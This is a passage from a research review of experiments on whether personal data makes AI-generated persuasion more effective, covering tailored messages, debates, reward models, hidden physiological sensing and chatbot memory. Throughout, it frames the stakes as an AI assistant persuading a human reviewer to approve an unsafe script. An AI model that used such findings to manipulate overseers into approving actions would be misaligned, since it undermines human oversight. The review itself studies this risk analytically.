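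The two sets of results are compatible. By autumn 2016 nearly every American had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, while fewer had firm views on the details of a particular policy. Arguments about a policy can also appeal to different values, such as fairness or cost. Still, few studies have tested political targeting directly. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) describes the research on whether it persuades people as scarce and scattered, so one new experiment could change the conclusions considerably.

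### Why gains differ between marketing, politics and health

Marketing studies report larger gains from matching than political studies do. In the review by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.24 for consumer choices, 0.17 for politics and 0.13 for health, although health studies also have a reputation for larger gains than political ones. The political average, from 44 studies, is higher than scepticism about political targeting might suggest, but it includes comparisons with mismatched messages.

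Part of the difference between marketing and politics arises because marketers usually quote ratios. The beauty campaign's 54% increase in purchases was a gain of about 0.005 pp, whereas the political ads that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved vote choice by 0.7 pp on average. The political effect is more than a hundred times larger in percentage points, even though most people would call it tiny. The settings also differed, since participants in a survey experiment watch the ad because the researchers ask them to, while many Facebook users barely glance at it.

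Prior opinions probably matter as well. Someone who has voted for the same party for twenty years has heard most of the arguments and may see a change of vote as a betrayal, but she has no reason to resist a well-matched appeal for an inexpensive face cream she has never heard of. The experiments in the review did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the larger effects for consumer products.

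Selective publication could inflate the figures for any field. Across the whole review, the average correlation was 0.21 in published articles and 0.15 in unpublished theses, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. College students showed larger effects than people recruited online (0.22 versus 0.15). Neither pattern explains why consumer studies in particular have larger effects, but both are reasons not to apply the consumer average to working professionals.

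Health trials often involve a harder test, because they are more likely to measure whether people changed their behaviour and to do so weeks or months later. This cannot fully explain their smaller effects, because matching also had less effect on attitudes in health studies (0.13) than in consumer studies (0.22). The kind of change may matter too. Matched messages had an average advantage of 0.21 when they encouraged people to do something, but only 0.12 when they asked people to stop or do less of something. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues warn that smoking trials account for much of the second group. These trials also tended to use longer messages and later follow-ups, so the review cannot separate the effect of the difficulty of quitting from the effects of study design. Clicking "allow" is a single, immediate action, and in that respect it is more like installing an app than quitting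 smoking.

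## Experiments with single messages written by language models

A language model can write each reader a new message in seconds, using facts about that reader. Personal data might therefore increase persuasion more when a model writes the messages than it did when campaigns chose among ready-made ones. The simplest test is to have a model write a single message that the reader cannot reply to.

Nearly all the models in these experiments, including GPT-3 and the early versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, date from before 2025. The newest, GPT-4.5, came out in early 2025. Current models are far more capable. They may tailor messages better, but they may also write better generic messages, so the advantage of tailoring could grow, shrink or stay the same.

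### Ratings of matched messages

The psychologist who led the Facebook campaigns ran some of the first experiments, with new colleagues. In one, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements. GPT-3 had written one ad in each pair for people high in a personality trait and the other for people low in it. Its prompts described the trait in only a short phrase. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted which ad people preferred, but agreeableness did not.

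People can prefer one ad to another without being persuaded by it. In a later experiment, 320 people each saw only one version of the iPhone ad, then rated how effective it was and said how much they would pay for the phone. They rated matching ads as more effective but were not willing to pay significantly more. Similarly, people gave higher ratings to speeches about climate action that matched their politics, but there was no significant difference in how much they would donate to the politician.

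Only the last experiment in the series compared tailored ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to the most extreme personality trait of each of 297 people. Those who first saw a tailored ad for Rome were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic one, with a confidence interval from roughly $5 to $230. For the sneakers, the difference was $5 and not statistically significant. Nobody saw an ad tailored to someone else, so the Rome result may not be due to the match alone. ChatGPT may write more vivid ads when asked to address a particular kind of person.

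In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used software to score ten real political Facebook ads from the UK on how well each would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated an ad as less persuasive the further its score was from their own openness. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. Matching ads to participants had no significant effect on ratings of GPT-3's ads and a significant effect on ratings of ChatGPT's, though less than half as large as for the original ads.

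Simchon and colleagues estimate that removing a typical mismatch between ad and reader would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale. The study had no generic ads, so the estimate measures the advantage of a well-matched ad over a less well-matched one, not the personalization premium.

Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. The two are related, but perceived persuasiveness leaves more than 80% of the variation in attitudes or intentions unexplained, so a message could easily gain in ratings without changing many minds.

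### Measured changes in opinion

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) instead measured the opinions of 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. For most of them, GPT-4 received one to nine of these facts and immediately wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four policy positions. Others read an argument that GPT-4 had written without personal data, or with false data. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the policy.

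The table gives the effect of each kind of message in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Policy | Correct data | No data | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The average premium was therefore −1.4 pp, which did not differ significantly from zero. Working back from the reported P value gives a confidence interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 pp. The experiment is strong evidence against a premium of several points for messages like these, but not against one of half a point. On China and NATO, the generic messages were significantly more persuasive than the tailored ones. The renewable energy result provides little evidence, because most people already supported the position, which left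 little room for support to increase.

More data did not clearly help either. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 pp, which was not significantly different from zero. By the same kind of calculation, going from one fact to nine could have changed the effect by about −0.6 to 2.6 pp, so the result does not rule out a worthwhile gain from more data.

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration and one on schools, with just over 1,800 people in each. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, except when the participant was neutral. It did so in one of four ways:

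- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's demographics, party and ideology
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling method in which the model asks questions that help people persuade themselves

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the effects did not increase in that order. Most of the treatments changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 pp, with no clear advantage for tailoring or conversation. The interview was often the weakest treatment, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. The results were similar for willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the model's position.

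Argyle and colleagues report that their design could reliably detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 percentage points. If "reliably" means the usual 80% of the time, the margin of error for a difference was about 1 percentage point. So a premium of 1 percentage point could have gone undetected, even though it would be a quarter or more of the total effect. Both kinds of conversation also used the participant's personal data, so comparing them with a generic message combines the effects of conversation and personalization and cannot isolate what the data added to a conversation.

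Argyle and colleagues conclude that influential theories of customization and elaboration may need to be revised or replaced. They think the quality of the arguments matters more. Their conclusion is a reasonable challenge to the idea that a message works better whenever it fits the recipient, but a weaker challenge to the elaboration likelihood model. The experiments did not test that model's main prediction, because they did not vary the strength of the arguments.

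### Whether the models tailored badly

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that political microtargeting may be a weak strategy, because the best case for a policy may have little to do with who is reading it. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have tailored its messages badly. The messages may have been based on inaccurate assumptions about what different groups believe. Or they may have matched a group's typical view but treated every member as typical, partly because training on human ratings can push models towards the most common answer. A Democrat who received an argument written for a stereotypical Democrat might well find it off-putting.

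Several findings support the idea that early models were poor at tailoring. GPT-3's two versions of the political ads differed by only 0.07 standard deviations in their openness scores, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's. When researchers gave ChatGPT several traits at once in pretests for the consumer experiments, it wrote a sentence for each trait instead of one coherent appeal, so they used only one trait per person. Participants in Hackenburg and Margetts's study also barely noticed the tailoring. Those who read a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic messages to say that it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to them.

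But the tailoring did have some effect. Messages tailored to false data were only half as persuasive as generic ones (3.1 against 6.2 percentage points), a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 must have changed something that mattered to readers, or perhaps the instruction to tailor made its writing worse in general.

A rough calculation can separate these possibilities. Suppose that tailoring makes any message worse by c, for example because it sounds stereotyped, and that a correct match then adds m while a mismatch subtracts m. The averages give:

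m − c = 4.8 − 6.2 = −1.4

−m − c = 3.1 − 6.2 = −3.1

Solving gives c ≈ 2.2 pp and m ≈ 0.9 pp. On these assumptions, a model that could tailor a message without spoiling it would have a premium of about 0.9 pp. This estimate is very uncertain because the difference between correct and false data was not significant. The assumption of symmetry may also be wrong. In the earlier experiment with liberal and conservative charity appeals, mismatched appeals did far more harm than matched appeals did good. If the same is true here, the benefit of correct data is less than 0.9 pp.

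Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4o to summarize the main argument of each text, then compared the summaries. The full texts differed between the generic and tailored conditions, but the arguments were largely the same. The researchers wanted this similarity so that differences in argument quality would not distort the comparison. It also means that personal data mainly changed how GPT-4 presented its case, so these experiments provide little evidence about an assistant that uses such data to choose a different argument.

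In both experiments, the researchers also told the model not to mention the personal details it was given. This makes sense for political messages from a stranger, since readers may dislike being targeted. A workplace assistant has less reason to leave such details out, and a reviewer may find it helpful rather than intrusive when the assistant quotes her.

### Donations and the cost of wrong data

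Caffier and colleagues measured behaviour, although the stakes were tiny. Each participant received a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities, each of which had a short social media post. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the participant and one tailored to a very different person. The first experiment had 658 participants and the second had 642.

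Personalized posts raised significantly more than generic ones only in the second experiment, where they received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The difference of 2.6 percentage points is large relative to the 11.1% that generic posts received, but it is worth about a quarter of a cent.

The researchers suggest that personalization worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. In the first, students and researchers had written for all 24 profiles. But GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so this explanation can only apply to the human-written posts. The advantage of personalized posts over generic ones did not differ significantly between human and model writers, but that doesn't show that personalization helped the model's posts. Participants rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts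 as no more persuasive than its generic ones in either experiment.

The design may also have exaggerated the premium. Participants saw all six posts on one page and divided a fixed sum among them. If someone moves one cent from a generic post to a personalized one, the gap between the two grows by two cents. A reviewer usually sees only one version of a request, so approval can't shift to it from another version.

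False personalization reduced donations in the first experiment, but in the second, falsely personalized posts received 11.0% of the bonus, almost the same share as generic posts. False personalization lowered the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts in both experiments. In the second, GPT-4.5's falsely personalized posts scored 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts. Human-written posts showed no significant effect of false personalization on persuasiveness ratings, perhaps because people tailored their posts less obviously.

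Wrong data can therefore cost a persuader more than correct data gains. Suppose that tailoring adds 1 pp when the data are right and loses 3.1 pp when they are wrong, as in the average for GPT-4's political messages. If the data are right with probability p, tailoring helps only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3.1

which requires p to be greater than about 0.76. A persuader that is less sure of its data should send the generic message.

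Models often have to guess what people are like, but their mistakes may weaken persuasion less than the false data did in these experiments. That data could be badly wrong. In the donation study, an older, religious, right-wing man would see posts for a young, secular, left-wing woman. An assistant with eight months of a reviewer's messages would rarely make an error like that. It would be more likely to take a joke seriously or assume that an old worry still matters, and the experiments did not test how much such errors would weaken persuasion. The assistant could also use only the facts it was sure of.

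### Why researchers disagree

Teeny and Matz's review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), is more positive. It surveys research that supports the effectiveness of AI personalization and sorts studies by the data they use, how they tailor messages and how they deliver them. Kellogg Insight, in an article about the review, writes that existing research commonly finds that individualized messages outperform generic ones. GPT-4's individualized political messages did not outperform its generic ones.

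Teeny and Matz had already criticized those results in a letter. They argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that personalizing with simple demographic facts rather than rich psychological data would be expected to produce a null result. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point but called the second puzzling. They replied that party, race, age and gender have long been known to shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts. They also noted that their own study measured attitude change directly, unlike several that Teeny and Matz cited. They added that they had never claimed personalization cannot work, and that they expected later experiments to find cases where it does.

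The disagreement could come from different outcomes or different comparisons. The main results line up as follows.

| Experiment | Outcome | Tailored text compared with | Advantage of tailored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone ads, one per person | Ratings | Mismatched ad | Yes |
| iPhone ads, one per person | Willingness to pay | Mismatched ad | Not significant |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT's ads | Ratings | Less well-matched ads | Yes, small |
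| Rome and sneaker ads | Ratings and willingness to pay | Generic ad | Rome only |
| Caffier and colleagues | Donations | Generic post | Second experiment only |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Opinions | Generic message | Not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Opinions | Generic message | Not significant |

The measured benefit of tailoring depends on what the tailored messages are compared with. On NATO, GPT-4's correctly tailored messages were nearly six times as persuasive as its falsely tailored ones, but less persuasive than the generic messages.

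The effect of personalization also depends on the outcome measured, but less consistently. In the iPhone experiment, the same people gave matching ads better ratings without offering significantly more money. This supports the warning in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) that ratings of a message may overstate how much it persuades. But in the donation study's second experiment, personalization increased donations and had no significant effect on ratings of persuasiveness for either kind of writer. So we can't discount every rating by a fixed amount.

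Neither factor explains the result for Rome, where tailored ads beat generic ones on both outcomes. The subject may be part of the reason, since an ad for a trip can offer museums to one person and nightlife to another, while there may be only a few good arguments for supporting NATO. Personalization may also affect consumers' behaviour. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that in a study of 21,000 consumers, personalized AI video ads attracted more clicks than generic videos. But novelty may explain some of those clicks, and clicking on an ad is very different from approving a script.

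The type of data is also a plausible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Political ideology, one of the simple facts given to GPT-4, predicted which climate speeches people preferred in the earlier consumer and political experiments. But those experiments compared liberal arguments with conservative ones, which makes a difference easier to find. The most direct test of Teeny and Matz's claim would give a model demographic data for some readers and psychological data for others, while keeping the topic, outcome and generic message the same. None of the experiments in the table did this.

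*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) hints that models may be better at general appeals than at personal ones. In the first experiment, participants chose a model's personality-tailored ads over those of human experts 51.1% of the time, which was not significantly more than half. In the second, the model's ads used widely effective techniques, such as appeals to authority or popularity, and participants chose them 59.1% of the time. But the second experiment also introduced images, so personalization may not explain the difference. Neither experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones.

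Meta-analysis cannot yet show how much personal data amplifies AI persuasion. Hölbling and colleagues found seven studies, with 12 estimates, that compared language models with human persuaders. On average, the models were about as persuasive as people, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations and an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Only one of the seven studies, a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, explicitly used personalization, and it tested conversations. All seven estimates for single messages came from studies of generic messages. Hölbling and colleagues also included only studies with a human comparison. This excluded experiments that compare a model's tailored messages only with its own generic ones, which is the best way to isolate the effect of personalization.

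The experiments on single messages also gave the models only personality scores or a few facts from a questionnaire, never anything the reader had written to someone else. Better statistics would not remove this limit. It may not matter much for most political topics, but a reviewer's old messages could contain her reasons for approving a similar script last month, and an assistant could repeat them to her in a single paragraph.

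## Experiments with personalized AI conversations

Even a chatbot that starts with no personal data can learn about a person from her replies. The personalization premium in a conversation is therefore only the extra persuasion that comes from personal data the chatbot would not have learned anyway.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 online debates with 900 Americans. Each participant debated a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, with either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers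 instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a final rating closer to the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
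|---|---|---|
| Human without data | (baseline) | |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to 77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | 26.0% to 160.7% |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people for whom it happens divided by the number for whom it doesn't. If 28 out of 100 reviewers approve an unsafe script, the odds of approval are 28/72, or 0.39. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.70, or about 41 approvals in 100, a gain of 13 percentage points. Misreading the figure as an 81.2% rise in the number of approvals would give 51. The same rise in odds adds fewer approvals when approval is rare. If only 5 reviewers in 100 would have approved, it adds about 4.

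Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a success rate. When GPT-4 with data and a human without data were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is the same finding in another form, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from 3 to 15.

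### What the 81.2% compares

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human debater without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. The table's estimates roughly separate the two effects. GPT-4 without data multiplied the odds by 1.219, and adding data multiplied them by about another 1.487 (1.812 ÷ 1.219).

Because of a calculation error, the original article reported this second step as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the generic version. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that the odds were 48.7% higher with personalized GPT-4 than with the generic version (interval −2.9% to 127.6%, P = 0.07), and write that this direct comparison cannot conclusively establish an advantage for personalization.

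The change from 0.04 to 0.07 matters less than the width of the interval. If 28 out of 100 reviewers would approve the script after a generic conversation, a 48.7% rise in odds means about 37 would approve it after a personalized one, with 27 and 47 at the ends of the interval. The experiment had only 150 people in each of the two AI groups, so its result is compatible with a very large benefit from personalization and with none.

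Later papers have nevertheless cited the comparison with humans as a measure of personalization. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites an "81.7% higher chance" of increasing agreement as a sign of how powerful personalization is. That number comes from an earlier, 820-participant version of the debate study, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), where it is also a rise in odds compared with human debaters.

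The mistake can affect the design of new experiments. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, give the right baseline in their introduction. But in calculating how many participants they need, they treat the 81.2% as an increase in the probability of persuasion due to personalization, and convert it to an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The direct comparison converts to about 0.22. Their study compared training methods and personalized all its AI texts, so it did not measure how much personalization adds. But a study designed to measure that, with a sample size based on 0.33, would recruit fewer than half the participants it needed if the true effect were 0.22.

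If the data helped GPT-4, it probably changed the model's arguments more than its writing style. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's personalized and generic debates, and suspect the model raised different issues. The same data didn't detectably help human debaters, perhaps because they had no extra time to read the profile and think about how to use it. They were also ordinary survey participants, unlike the elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

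### Three ways to use personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the premium far more precisely, in three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. They gave the AI personal data in three ways:

- In the prompt, the model received the participant's opening opinion and the participant's written explanation of it.
- In fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, the researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. About half of these examples included the participant's opinion, explanation and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
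- The third method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. It had learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers gave the reward model the participant's data in a random half of the conversations.

Personal data had a real but very small effect, adding an average of 0.43 pp across all methods and experiments (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The methods had similar effects, and none added more than 1 pp. A basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 pp, about twenty times the average gain from personal data.

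Other changes to the AI usually made more difference.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal data, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power used in training | 1.59 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a single message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
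| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personal data increased persuasion the least of the techniques compared, but only by a small margin, since the reward model improved commercial models by only 0.63 pp. The reward model helped a small open-source model more, raising its effect from about 6 pp to 9 pp without personal data. Someone who wanted to build a more persuasive system would have had better options than collecting information about its targets.

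The most effective prompt, the information prompt, told models to focus on facts and evidence. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion, so personal data added about as much as one or two more claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade. When the newer GPT-4o received the information prompt, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

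Lin and colleagues' 2025 experiments on voters, published in *Nature*, had similar results. According to *Personalized to Persuade*, the chatbots in three of these experiments tailored their answers to participants' stated political preferences, and an analysis after the fact identified personalization as the most effective strategy. But a fourth experiment compared personalized answers with non-personalized ones and found no significant difference.

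The two kinds of analysis can disagree because a model may personalize more when a participant gives it more information. People who explain themselves at length may also be more open to discussion, and so change their minds more often regardless of what the model does. Randomly withholding personalization removes this problem. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, attributes the models' persuasiveness to the many factual claims they make. He adds that accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

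### Why a conversation may already be tailored

Information about a person may still be useful to a persuader, even though the premium was small. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Someone who opposed a housing policy because it might raise rents could say so in her first reply, and the generic chatbot would then have much the same information as a personalized one that had read her explanation beforehand.

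For example, suppose that knowing a person's main objection makes a chatbot 3 pp more persuasive, and that 80% of people state their objection early in the conversation. Personal data then helps only with the other 20%, so the premium falls from 3 pp to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 pp. Withholding the data would have little effect, even though the chatbot relies heavily on knowing the objection.

This explanation would also help reconcile the results of the political conversations with those of the debates. Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so many participants argued for positions they didn't hold, and what they said was a poor guide to their real views. GPT-4 also had only three short turns. Demographic facts may have been more useful there because the debates revealed less about participants. But the estimate from the debates is so imprecise that the two results may not actually differ.

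Other results fit the explanation less well. If conversation replaces personal data, then personal data should increase persuasion more in single messages, where the AI cannot learn from replies. Yet GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. This does not rule out the explanation, because the messages were tailored using demographic and political facts rather than people's own reasons.

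Learning about people can also make an AI less persuasive. One of Hackenburg and colleagues' prompts used deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Another told the model to appeal to the participant's moral values. Both were significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt, perhaps because they left less room for facts. This suggests that personalization may add little for a different reason, which is that the same evidence persuades most people, whatever their background.

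Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, researchers could give the same personal data to some chatbots that can see a person's replies and some that cannot, and keep the topics the same. The conversations in Argyle and colleagues' study cannot separate the explanations because they all used personal data. The same problem affects a well-known experiment in which dialogues with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Annie, Are You Okay?* puts the reduction at about 20%, lasting two months. *Personalized to Persuade* points out that every treatment conversation was personalized.

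Even if conversation can replace personal data, it reveals only what people are willing to say. The reviewer might readily tell the assistant that she worries about losing customer records. She would be much less likely to mention that her manager once scolded her in public, or that she approves almost anything on a Friday afternoon. Hackenburg and colleagues' models had no facts like these. All their data about participants came from questions the participants had answered minutes earlier, knowing they were in a study.

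An approval request may also involve no conversation. If the assistant sends one message and the reviewer clicks "allow" or "deny", the assistant can't learn from her replies, so what it already knows about her could matter more.

### When personal facts bear on the decision

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the use of the data matters. In both, GPT-5.4 connected its arguments to participants' backgrounds, but the results were opposite.

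In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people from the UK read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for risks, but an AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. For some participants, the assistant explained its arguments with analogies to their work, studies or hobbies. Separately, the researchers made the assistant either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. All versions used the same arguments.

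When the assistant's tone was neutral, adding the personal analogies made it about 7 points less persuasive (interval roughly −14 to −1), measured by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth alone reduced persuasion by about the same amount. The assistant that was both warm and personalized was more persuasive than either of these, but 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral, generic one, a difference that was not significant.

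The analogies made answers about 21 words longer without adding any information about the flood budget. They may have diluted the arguments or made the intention to persuade more obvious. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither cue alone had a significant effect. But adding the personal references also changed the length and readability, so the adjustment can't show whether the references themselves did any harm.

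Between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. Most of them sided with an AI against experts even without personalization, at least when the city was imaginary and a mistake had no consequences for them.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* found that personalization made an AI much more persuasive in an experiment on ranking stocks. Some participants talked to an AI that knew their values and had to connect every reply to a concrete fact about their lives, such as their age, job, income or household. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without this personalization. By a rough calculation, the interval around this 24-point difference is 12 to 36 points. Personalization also about doubled the odds of greater movement towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval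 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

The generic AI in this experiment also had each participant's ranking of the stocks and the reasons for it, which is very similar to the data that Hackenburg and colleagues put in their personalized prompts. The premium therefore came from adding other personal data to what participants had already said about their choice. Conversation evidently doesn't always make other personal data redundant.

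The difference probably arose because someone's age and income are relevant to how she should invest, while her hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget. For example, a young person with a steady income can wait longer for a risky stock to pay off. The AI could use these facts as reasons, even though the researchers had assigned the ranking it had to argue for without regard to the participant. It could presumably have found a personal reason for the opposite ranking just as easily.

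The kind of decision probably also matters. The researchers chose three stocks that were about equally good, so a small change in opinion could reverse a ranking. The 24-point difference is therefore not directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 percentage points, which measures movement on an opinion scale.

Participants noticed the personalization and felt that the AI had influenced them more. But their ratings of its correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence and answer quality were not detectably higher, so a company that checked only whether its staff trusted an assistant more could miss this kind of effect. An exploratory analysis suggests that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence. The experiment had 60 people in each of its four groups and needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of its effect.

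### Hidden physiological signals

People give away some personal data without knowing it, so it never comes up in conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use such data. They had 24 people talk to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations, in which the chatbot argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, the model received summaries of these measurements with each reply. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the first two conversations.

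While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot that received the signals as 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all the conversations, opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without it, equivalent to 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval 1 to 18). Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%).

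This premium is more than twenty times the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but it could come entirely from differences in the chatbot's instructions. When sensing was on, the prompt also included instructions to infer the person's state, adapt to it and choose a suitable tone. The researchers removed these instructions along with the signals when they turned sensing off.

In a smaller test before the main study, judges compared replies and noticed adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the signals and the instruction to use them, 15.1% with the instruction alone, and 2.8% with the signals alone. The signals changed what the model wrote when it was told to use them, but the judges did not measure whether the changes made the replies more persuasive.

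The chatbot also asked fewer questions when sensing was on. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% when sensing was off. It may have been more persuasive simply because it asserted more, and a prompt could make it do that without any sensors.

After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Disclosure may protect people, but the disclosed conversations always came last, when participants may have been tired or used to the chatbot. There was also no clear evidence that disclosure reduced the change in their opinions.

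### Memory over several days

None of these experiments gave a model a participant's existing chat history, work messages or social media posts. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Tailored to you*, a study of chatbot memory. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier sessions, a second group's had a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and psychology, and a third group's had no personal data.

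The study measured reliance on the AI rather than persuasion towards a fixed position, and one of its tests resembles an overseer's job. After the last session, participants worked with AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household item. Some suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average than the group without personal data, with an interval of about −0.3 to 0.5. The result for the survey profile was similar, so personalization did not detectably weaken participants' ability to catch the AI's mistakes.

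The memory group did accept an average of 0.48 more plausible suggestions. Memory may have made people more receptive to the AI without making them careless. But the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of outcomes tested, so the difference may be due to chance.

Personalization also made people report following the chatbot's advice less at first. On the first day, both personalized groups scored roughly 0.4 standard deviations below the group without personal data. The chatbot had no stored memories of the memory group yet, so memories cannot explain that group's lower score. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalize may be responsible. Similarly, trying to tailor GPT-4's political messages may have made them worse, whether or not the data was correct.

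The survey group closed about half of the gap over the following days, by the last session. This may be because people got used to a chatbot that knew so much about them. If so, experiments with a single conversation could underestimate what personal data adds over months of contact.

Repeated contact had clearer effects than personal data did. Over the days of the study, all three groups, including the one whose chatbot kept no memory from one day to the next, felt closer to the chatbot, saw it as more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. These changes appeared after less than two hours of conversation in total. A reviewer who has worked with an assistant for eight months may have come to rely on it even if it has never read her messages.

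## How persuasive AI is without personal data

An assistant that has never read the reviewer's messages may still persuade her to run the script. In the large 2025 experiments, where personalization added an average of only 0.43 percentage points, a basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points. In more recent experiments, with a better prompt and mostly newer models, AI moved opinions by about 13 points without personal data.

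### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed a UK policy position by text for a median of 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments.

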